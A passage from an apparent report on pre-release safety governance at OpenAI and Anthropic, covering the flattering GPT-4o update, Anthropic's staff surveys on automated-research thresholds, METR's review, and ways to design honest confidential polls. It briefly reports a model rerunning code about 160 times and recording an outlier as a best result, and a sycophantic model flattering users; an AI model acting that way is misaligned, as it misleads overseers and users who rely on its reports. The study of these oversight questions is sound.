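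In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman told staff that December to make "better use of user signals". Thumbs-up ratings are one such signal, and a more flattering model would have helped to reach the goal for daily users, though Altman may have meant that staff should use the signals more carefully.

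### What the Safety Advisory Group sees

OpenAI's formal process would probably not have caught HH, because the Safety Advisory Group reviews only dangers far more severe than flattery. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The April 2025 version, published ten days before the company finished releasing HH, omits persuasion and covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI later conceded that it had reviewed general behaviour less formally than these dangers.

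When the framework does cover a model, staff write the group a Capabilities Report with the results of the automated tests and any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to read them. A tester's doubt can reach the group through this report if whoever compiles it includes the doubt. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works, what risk remains and where the information is weak. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion.

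The group then makes its recommendation, and OpenAI asks it to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The company's leaders appoint members for one-year terms and choose the chair, who settles any question the group can't agree on. Because the people who hear members' objections also decide whether to reappoint them, members have a reason to hold back, though nothing suggests that OpenAI has removed anyone for objecting often. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework has no procedure like NASA's for recording a member's dissent.

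The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee receives both technical assessments of current and future models and reports on what happens after release, and it regularly meets representatives of the safety and security teams. Directors could use those meetings to ask about doubts that a written assessment leaves out.

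Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. This addresses a problem described by a former employee, who told Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" inside OpenAI and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. But employees can request the summary only if they know a review is under way.

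In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI must now write down why a model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Doubters could then point out that one of those conditions has occurred, without having to argue the whole case again. The framework adds harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

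The hardest case for this process was Astra, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that, based on both test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

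Expert judgement did count here, but it matched the test results, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do if its experts were worried and the tests were reassuring, as happened with HH. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later. It didn't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended in either its August announcement of the pause or its summary of Astra's safety, so outsiders can't tell whether the group's members agreed.

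### A partner that did not wait

A review can also fail because a company releases the model first. OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main partner, had a Deployment Safety Board to examine new models. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

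Campbell testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk lost, but the weakness she described doesn't depend on who was right about the mission. Microsoft had the model and could switch it on without the board's approval. A company that wants a binding sign-off could keep the model from running for users, including on a partner's computers, until the reviewers have approved it.

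### How much weight a tester's unease deserves

Lambert's experience suggests that companies shouldn't always listen to uneasy testers, even though HH might seem to show that they should. He wrote in Interconnects that weird models are common in AI development, that it can be very hard to work out what is off about one, and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, and most updates turn out fine, executives can learn very little from their unease.

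Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, and five have a serious fault. Its testers are uneasy about four of the faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones.

| | Serious fault | No serious fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers uneasy | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Testers satisfied | 1 | 76 | 77 |

Even with testers this good, an update that worries them has only a 17% chance of being faulty. If the company blocks every such update, it delays 19 sound ones to stop four bad ones. This is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about five times as much harm as a delay. If the testers were uneasy about half of the sound updates, it would have to do about 12 times as much. For a product that 500 million people used every week, a bad release could easily be more than 12 times as harmful as a delay, but an executive can't calculate the required ratio without knowing how often the testers raise false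 alarms.

OpenAI has said that some testers were rightly uneasy about HH, but it has not disclosed how they felt about its other updates to GPT-4o. If they were just as uneasy about all of them, their warning about HH carried no information, but if they were happy with the rest, the warning should have stopped the launch. Their view of GG would be especially interesting, since GG was also sycophantic and had passed the company's other checks.

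To build a proper record, a company would ask every tester about every candidate, including those that nobody complains about. Testers would answer in writing before seeing the measurements or each other's answers, as the engineers did in Feynman's poll. Each would give a probability and a checkable prediction, such as "users will complain about flattery within two weeks". The company would also have to decide in advance what counts as a fault, because after a bad launch almost any earlier complaint can look like a warning. It should score its automated tests and user trials in the same way, since executives trusted them even though at least two sycophantic updates in a row had passed them.

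If the company blocks an update that worried its testers, it doesn't find out whether they were right. It can reduce this problem by later running the blocked version through a test designed for the suspected fault.

At five major updates a year, collecting useful statistics would also take far too long. A quicker method is to mix versions with known faults into the candidates without telling the testers which ones they are. OpenAI already has two such versions, GG and HH. With a few dozen trials, it could estimate within weeks how often each tester notices a real fault and how often they suspect a sound model.

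OpenAI could also have briefly delayed HH instead of launching or blocking it. The executives could have asked the testers what felt off, then spent a few days measuring it. They would only have needed to think the testers' judgement was worth checking, even if they didn't trust it. Anthropic's work had already shown that a company could test for sycophancy.

Events rarely confirm or rule out catastrophic risks, so a track record or a quick test is harder to get for them. A company that wants its staff's judgement of those risks has to ask without knowing how reliable that judgement is.

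## Anthropic's staff surveys on whether a model crosses a danger threshold

In November 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 employees whether the model could do the job of a junior researcher, an ability that its safety framework treated as dangerous. It added the survey because its automated tests had stopped giving a clear answer. For the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, a survey of 16 employees became the main evidence.

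### Tests that the models outgrew

A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic warned that progress might then move faster than its methods for assessing and reducing risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy therefore included a capability threshold, AI R&D-4, for models able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". Once a model reached it, the company had to protect the model from theft to the standard of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. It also had to write a case identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

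The company's tests could show that a model had not crossed this threshold but could not confirm that it had. Junior researchers have to be able to speed up a program or train a small model, so a model that fails at such tasks can't do their job. A model that passes might still be unable to do it, because the job also takes weeks of planning and cooperation with other people. The tests were therefore useful only while models failed them. The scores below include those of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic assessed after Opus 4.6.

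| Test | Reference level | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300×, about 40 hours of expert work | 252× | 190×, or 427× with experimental software around the model | 399× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4×, about 4 to 8 hours | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Suite of scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |
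| Writing a compiler, harder cases | 90%, about 40 hours | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Anthropic had been confident that any model scoring below 0.6 on the research projects fell short of the threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. By the time of Opus 4.6, the company considered most of the tests useless for ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold, and planned to drop them.

Instead of writing longer tests, Anthropic argued that a set of tasks representing a researcher's whole job might cost more, and measure less, than a study of what the model did for the company's own researchers. Those researchers had already noticed failures that the short tests missed. They found that Opus 4.5 excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked a human colleague's grasp of the overall goal.

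### Three surveys and their answers

Anthropic changed the survey each time it ran it.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, mostly from the company's 30 heaviest users | 16, from a wider range of technical roles | 18 |
| Could the model already replace a junior researcher? | 0 yes | 2 yes | 1 yes |
| Could it within three months, with better software around it? | No such question reported | 3 likely, 11 unlikely | 4 gave it a 50% chance |
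| Follow-up | None reported | With the five who gave the higher answers | None |
| Anthropic's summary | None of 18 | None of 16 | The figures above |

The 18 people in the first survey each spent more than two hours trying to get Opus 4.5 to do their own research tasks. They kept notes and transcripts, and estimated how much more productive the model made them. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the model as below the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job and their median estimate of the productivity boost was less than threefold. Nobody thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two people called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimate was that it doubled productivity.

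Setting the rule in advance kept anyone from changing the cutoff after seeing the answers, but the cutoff was lenient. Eight of the 18 could have said the model was able to replace a junior researcher, and the company would still have met the first half of its rule. If eight experienced users had believed that, an executive would have had good reason to worry.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recruited people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Anthropic did not set a fixed rule this time, and said only that it would expect a model past the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all parts of the company's research.

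The new question also covered the near future. Anthropic asked participants whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and access to other programs) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

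The organisers wrote to all five people who had given the higher answers. Several had also said things that conflicted with those answers, such as that the model would probably fail at week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company then announced that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement within three months, and said it had based its decision primarily on this survey.

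Readers who reached the detailed account of the survey could see how the first answers had split. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) omitted the split and stated that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold "as defined". It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

The first answers imply an average probability of about 22%, if the eleven who said "unlikely" all meant zero, the three who said "likely" meant just over 50%, and the two who said "already" meant 100%. Any other reading that takes the answers at face value gives a higher average. The average means little if the five who said "likely" or "already" had misunderstood the question, but a company that rates a risk as very low needs strong evidence before it replaces a figure of at least 22% with "none".

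### What was at stake in the answers

The survey mattered less to the release of Opus 4.6 than its place in the argument suggests. Crossing the threshold would have required a sabotage risk report and ASL-3 security. Anthropic had already promised in November to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on judgements like this one, and Opus 4.6 was already getting ASL-3 security. If the company had accepted all five of the higher answers, it could probably have released the model on the same day with the same protections.

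This may have made candour easier. It also isn't obvious whether staff would have leaned towards yes or no. Answering yes exposed the model to more scrutiny, but it also complimented something many of them had helped to build. Engineers who doubted the shuttle's seals were giving bad news to a manager with a launch to make, whereas an employee who thinks highly of a model's abilities may be telling managers something they like to hear.

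Anthropic described its case that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold as weaker than for any previous model. It wrote that the model was in a "gray zone" where the margin to the threshold was unclear, and that models would probably cross it soon. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought its system for deciding had broken down, because the company was "relying on vibes". He added that every other company's system was worse.

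### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had given METR the survey's questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and some unpublished results. METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

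One of its main objections was that the lowest probability participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked the same box as 16 people who put it at one in a thousand, and Anthropic could have reported "none of the participants" in both cases. Even if every participant ticked that box, their answers couldn't support a rating of very low.

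The wording also hinted at the expected answer. Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants at the top that it was a main input to ruling ASL-4 in or out. It labeled the table with the crucial question as covering capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but suspected that the title and opening made people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4. It also worried that the table's label could lead them to understate what the model could do. METR considered these minor issues, along with the small number of participants.

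METR also counted the follow-up as a minor issue. It pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. The summaries gave it no reason to think the organisers had pressed anyone hard, but it had not seen the messages.

Following up only with people who gave one answer can distort the count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose that four of 16 people think a model is likely to qualify and twelve don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people will then tick "likely", three of them by mistake. If the organisers write only to those six, they will correct the three mistakes but miss the person who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. The count will fall from six to three, whereas writing to all 16 people would have given the correct count of four. Anthropic had a good reason to check answers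 that contradicted each other, but the same reason applied to the eleven people it did not contact in its own survey.

One of the five never clearly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted them among those who thought the model fell short of the threshold. In its original review, METR rated this a significant issue and said an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. Anthropic miscounted only one person, but that person's first answer was one of the five that implied the most risk.

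METR wrote a second version of its review to reflect two changes it expected Anthropic to make to the risk report. Anthropic would correct what the report said about the missing answer, and would add the word "modest" before "scaffolding", because the questionnaire had described the improvements as modest and the report had not. The second version leaves out both points, but METR advised readers to use the original, in which it judged the report as Anthropic first published it.

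METR also doubted whether staff can answer such questions well, which better boxes and wording would not resolve. It based this doubt on its own randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers. In the best-known trial, from 2025, experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by about 19%. METR was especially sceptical that people could estimate how much more a model they had not used much might do with better software. But the developers in the trial had overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their answers would have overstated what Opus 4.6 could do, and the model would have been safer than the survey implied.

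METR's other significant objections were to what Anthropic inferred from the survey. A model might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. This would not be full automation, but it could speed up AI development enormously. Staff could therefore correctly answer no while the danger that the threshold stands for might still be present. Anthropic had also assumed that a model could automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

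METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the risk report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. With only the risk report to rely on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

The same evidence is a rough check on the five higher answers. The three months in the question ended in about May 2026, and nobody had reported by then that Opus 4.6 was doing an entry-level researcher's job, so the eleven sceptics were probably right. The check is weak because Anthropic already had a stronger model and may never have spent three months trying to get the most out of Opus 4.6.

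For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or a space to enter any percentage. It also asked Anthropic to describe how much access participants had to the model and for how long. Finally, it asked Anthropic to publish measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power.

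Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review or, under a confidentiality agreement, asked for redactions. It removed nothing from the text and published no objection. An outside critic who needs the company's permission may soften a point without being asked, but METR disclosed the veto right and said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future.

### A new threshold and the officer's judgement

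Anthropic had meanwhile replaced the threshold. Under version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses the new threshold if it can either substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

Replacing a whole research staff is much harder than replacing one junior member, so a survey that finds the model unable to do the junior member's job is good evidence that it does not meet the first condition. The same survey is poor evidence about the second condition, for the reason METR gave.

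By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic had surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had with Opus 4.6, but this time it published the answers without following up.

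Publishing the answers unaltered was an improvement, although the company's remark encouraged readers to discount them. A survey this small can also measure very little. Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model, yet about the same share of people thought it might soon qualify as had thought so of Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. The two groups may have understood the question differently, and with so few people, a couple of them changing their answers would be enough to hide a real difference.

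Anthropic now based the decision mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's qualitative judgement rather than on the survey. The officer had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic considered the judgement well informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult" to show outsiders the basis for it.

The company published three examples of the model at work to convey the officer's impression. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and kept finding more after twice asking it to check its facts. In another, the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software worked, when a single test would have settled it. In the third, it reran identical code about 160 times in the hope of a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best result.

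These examples explain better than a vote count why a researcher would not trust the model with a project. But Anthropic picked them by searching internal reports of problems, with Claude's help, and such a search would find failures in any model. The examples can't show how often the model succeeds, or whether a few spectacular successes would make up for the failures.

In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found either that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or that the model had carried out a person's plan. As with the survey, the company investigated only reports that implied high ability, but this time it acknowledged that doing so introduced some bias.

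### From a fourfold gain to a doubling

Anthropic separately asked technical staff how productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI at all. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times as productive. Anthropic took this seriously but denied that it implied a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and each further gain takes more work than the last.

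The company estimated that staff would have to report a gain roughly ten times larger before progress doubled. A simple model shows how much rests on that estimate. Suppose that progress grows as a fixed power of research output:

progress = output^a

If it takes a fortyfold gain in output to double progress, the exponent a is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. If a were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double progress, and the model would meet the second condition of the threshold. The fourfold figure came from employees, but whether the model counted as dangerous depended on a, which staff surveys can't provide.

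The survey figure may not be reliable either. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, complained that almost nothing was public about how Anthropic had conducted this survey, and asked the company to publish the question. The wording matters because "four times as productive" can mean writing four times as much code or finishing valuable projects in a quarter of the time.

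Anthropic also had a measurement that pointed to acceleration. It combined hundreds of test results into one index of ability and found that its models had recently been improving between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the period. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they said AI had given them no significant help. The company called this its most direct evidence but could publish few details because the research was sensitive. Researchers have an incentive to credit themselves rather than their tools, so the outside reviewers who received more detail had good reason to ask for records made at the time.

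A judgement about one model can also settle the question for later ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. If so, the company's earlier verdict on Mythos Preview also applies to Opus 4.8, and any mistake in that verdict carries over.

Anthropic's confidence fell over the summer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) says the company's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, saw signs that models were getting better at automated research. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, describes the rating for automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction. The company's overall rating in February had been "very low". *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post,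 adds that abilities were growing at an increasing rate but had not reached the doubling named in the policy.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of that report but had not done so when the report appeared, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### A question about ability

Outsiders could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey in detail, and METR could find a miscounted reply, because Anthropic published how the first answers had split and then gave METR the questionnaire. Few AI companies publish anything comparable. A company that didn't survey its staff, or kept the answers private, would not be open to the same criticism.

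All three surveys asked what a model could do, so the results would not show whether employees thought the company should release it. An employee might answer that a model can't replace a junior researcher and still oppose its release, perhaps because its safeguards are weak or the testers ran out of time. Another might think that the model has crossed the threshold but that the protections are good enough to release it. The organisers also knew who had given each answer, since they wrote to five people about theirs, so objecting to a launch in the survey would have been risky.

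Anthropic disclosed that employees had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company thought the risk was small with this model, but warned that under tight deadlines teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. The survey's 16 participants gave their views on whether Opus 4.6 could replace a colleague, but Anthropic did not report asking them whether the people testing it had had enough time.

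## How to design a confidential poll before a release

A poll on whether a release is safe, unlike Anthropic's surveys, has to ask about the release itself. Its organisers then have to interpret conflicting answers.

In an invented example, an AI company asks 16 people who worked on a model to estimate, two weeks before launch, the chance that the company will have to withdraw it within 90 days. As in Feynman's poll, everyone writes down a number before hearing anyone else's. Twelve people write 1% and four write 40%.

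### Reading a split result

The median, the middle value when the answers stand in order, is 1%. The mean is 10.75% (12 × 1 plus 4 × 40, divided by 16). An executive who saw only the median would not learn that anyone was worried. The median would still be 1% if the four had written 99%, or if three more people had joined them. The mean reflects the four higher answers but hides the split, since nobody wrote 10.75%. One person can also move it a long way. If 15 people wrote 1% and one wrote 100%, the mean would be 7.2%. Showing executives all 16 numbers is simpler, and they fit on one line.

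Executives then have to decide whom to believe. If everyone has seen the same test results and the four are just more anxious people, the twelve are probably nearer the truth. But suppose the four spent a week holding long conversations with the model and saw its safeguards weaken after an hour, while the summary the others read covered only short conversations. The twelve answers of 1% would then all rest on that one summary, and the company would learn little more from twelve of them than from one. Drazen Prelec, an MIT researcher whose methods appear below, told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is "concentrated in small groups".

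Four answers can also rest on a single piece of evidence, for example if the four people sit together and one has described an alarming transcript to the rest. The four may also have counted a brief outage as a withdrawal. To tell these cases apart, the poll has to ask what each person has seen, because no method of averaging can recover that from the numbers.

### Rewarding honest numbers

A company can reward accurate forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores available to an employee who privately believes the chance of withdrawal is 40%.

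| Number the employee writes | Score if the company withdraws the model | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.392 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.280 |
| 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.280 |

The honest answer has the lowest expected score, and this holds for any belief. If the employee believes q and writes p, the expected score is

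q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the employee writes, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Economists call a rule with this property strictly proper.

Suppose the company pays each participant $1,000 minus $1,000 times the score. Writing 1% instead of 40% costs the employee $152 on average. But the employee also expects managers to find out who gave pessimistic answers, and thinks each percentage point on the form will cost $5 in future pay. The employee then does best by writing 15%, which gives up $62.50 in expected prize money but saves $125 in future pay. To bring the employee within one point of an honest answer, the company would have to raise the $1,000 to $25,000. For small risks, the reward for honesty almost vanishes, as it does in a betting market. Someone who believes the risk is 2% but writes 1% loses an average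 of ten cents under the original prize.

Owning shares in the company adds to the problem. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that earlier work on forecasts for decisions assumed that the forecasters had no direct interest in what the company decided, which is true of few people at an AI company. Hiding who wrote which number removes the $5 penalty and costs much less than a $25,000 prize.

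Explaining the rewards in detail can make people answer less truthfully. *Belief Elicitation* describes experiments in which better forecasts earned a better chance of winning a prize. The participants knew the true probability, so the researchers could tell when they misreported it. When participants had full information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the figures on the incentives. A company could therefore tell staff that honest answers score best and give the formula only to those who ask.

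### Anonymity among 16 people

In a small group, people can sometimes work out a colleague's answer even when nobody's name is on the form. Suppose a dashboard shows the running mean of the invented poll, which is 8.8% after 15 answers and 10.75% after 16. Anyone who knows who answered last can calculate that this person wrote 40% (16 × 10.75 − 15 × 8.8). The organisers should publish nothing until the poll closes. They should not break the results down by team either, since a biology team of three would have almost no anonymity. Readers can also recognise the author of a written comment by its style or by details that only one tester could know, so someone outside the management line should paraphrase the comments.

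The choice of who runs the poll involves a trade-off between protection and usefulness.

| Method | Who could link an answer to a person | Follow-up questions | Prizes for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company form with a staff login | System administrators, and any manager who can order them to look | Easy | Easy |
| Company form with unrecorded single-use links | Nobody by design, though server logs may reveal it | Only to the whole group | Difficult |
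| Outside pollster who keeps the names | The pollster | Through the pollster | Through the pollster |

Most employees can't inspect the polling software, so they have to trust the employer they may be criticising when it says the poll is anonymous. An outside pollster reduces that problem, but the company has to tell the pollster about an unreleased model, and the pollster depends on the company for its fee. A court could also order either of them to hand over its records. They can limit this risk by deleting the names on a fixed date after scoring the forecasts.

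A pollster can use codes to pay people without putting their names on their answers. In a study of 32 Princeton students, reported in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) had each student mark the answer sheet with a code known only to the administrator who handed out the bonuses. For 16 people and a question this sensitive, an outside pollster using codes is probably the best arrangement. The poll would be confidential rather than anonymous, but the pollster could go back to all 16 and ask what they meant.

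### Answers protected by a coin

Staff who trust neither the software nor the pollster can protect themselves by using a coin or another random device when they answer. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) describes a method in which each person secretly spins a pointer that lands on A or B, then says only whether it matches the group they belong to. The interviewer cannot tell from the answer which group the person is in.

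Two coin tosses do the same job. The company asks, "Should we delay this release?" Each employee tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Half the answers are then truthful, and a quarter of all answers are yeses that come from the coin, so

share of yes = 0.5 × true share + 0.25

true share = 2 × share of yes − 0.5

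If a quarter of the staff want a delay, 37.5% of answers should be yes, or six out of 16. The actual share can differ because the coin flips are random. The standard error of the estimated share who want a delay, roughly the size of a typical miss, is 2 × √(0.375 × 0.625 / n) for n people, which is about 24 percentage points for 16 people and 5 points for 400.

With 16 people, the coin method is close to useless. If a quarter of them wanted a delay, the estimate would still be zero or negative more than one time in five. If the company asked directly and all four doubters lied, the result would be off by 25 percentage points, which is hardly worse than the coin method's typical error. The coins also give only partial protection. A manager who learned that an employee had said yes should raise the chance that the employee wants a delay from 25% to 50%.

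The coins are more useful in a survey of several hundred people. Warner worked out a case with 1,000 respondents in which 60% belonged to group A and 30% of those members would deny it if asked directly. Direct questions would underestimate the group's share by 18 percentage points. Using a pointer that landed on A 70% of the time would cut the mean squared error by about 95%, provided that everyone then answered honestly. A large AI company could use the method to ask all its research staff whether they had withheld a concern about the last release.

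### Questions that events may never settle

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "Should we delay this release?" because nothing that happens later will show which answer was correct. In 2004 Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which scores people's answers against other people's answers. Each person picks one of several answers and predicts what share of the group will pick each. The score for an answer is

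ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted earn points, and answers that turn out to be less common lose them. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the four doubters in the invented company answer "yes" and predict that 20% of the group will do the same. The other twelve answer "no" and predict that 5% will say "yes". The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is about 7%, and the actual share is 25%, so "yes" scores ln(0.25 ÷ 0.07), or about 1.3. The same calculation gives "no" a score of about −0.2.

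Under this rule, a truthful answer can be expected to score better than a lie if people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) uses the example of exaggerated tax deductions. People who have exaggerated theirs tend to think the practice is more common than honest taxpayers do, and they know honest taxpayers think it is rare. They should therefore expect a truthful yes to be more common than the group predicts. The same reasoning works for a doubter who believes most colleagues are confident, as long as the doubter still expects more doubt than the confident colleagues do.

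Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third were made up. Some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know (25 cents in the second experiment).

| What participants were paid for | Invented items "recognised", first experiment (133 people) | Second experiment (117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 20% | 24% |
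| Claiming to know items | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum score | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the incentive to exaggerate, and people still claimed to know about as many real items as those paid just for taking part. The payment for claiming items resembles a career incentive to sound confident. But in the first experiment Weaver and Prelec deliberately made honesty worth more. A participant could expect $8.33 from telling the truth and could gain only about $4.17 by claiming to know everything. An AI company can't easily pay its staff twice what they think they would lose by being candid.

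*Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, a later paper by Schoenegger and Verheyen, describes a test planned for 700 participants, who were asked how far they agreed with seven statements on subjects such as determinism and the morality of torture. Participants paid under the truth serum did not answer significantly differently from those paid a plain fee. The study also found weak evidence that merely having to predict other people's answers changed what participants said about themselves. The method may have had little to correct, because few people gain anything by lying about determinism. Doubts about a launch are opinions too, but staff have a reason to hide them, so neither experiment closely matches a pre-release poll.

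The original method can also reward lying in small groups. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give a three-person example in which a participant expects to score −0.45 by telling the truth and 0.30 by lying. The method becomes reliable in large enough groups, but the size needed depends on beliefs that the organisers don't know. Witkowski and Parkes's version works with three or more people, but only for yes/no questions. It takes a colleague's prediction, moves it up if the participant said yes or down if they said no, and scores the result against a third person's answer, using one minus the Brier score. In the same example, telling the truth then scores 0.79 on this part of the score and lying scores 0.66.

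Both versions assume that everyone would hold the same beliefs before considering their own private evidence. Secrecy between teams makes that doubtful at an AI company. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the original truth serum also has equilibria in which people answer dishonestly and earn at least as much as they would by being honest. Staff could end up in one of these equilibria if they all expect each other to support the launch. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a betting market for questions whose answers nobody can ever check. That design assumes that traders' information is independent given the true answer, which would not hold if four of them had read the same transcript.

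### The "surprisingly popular" answer

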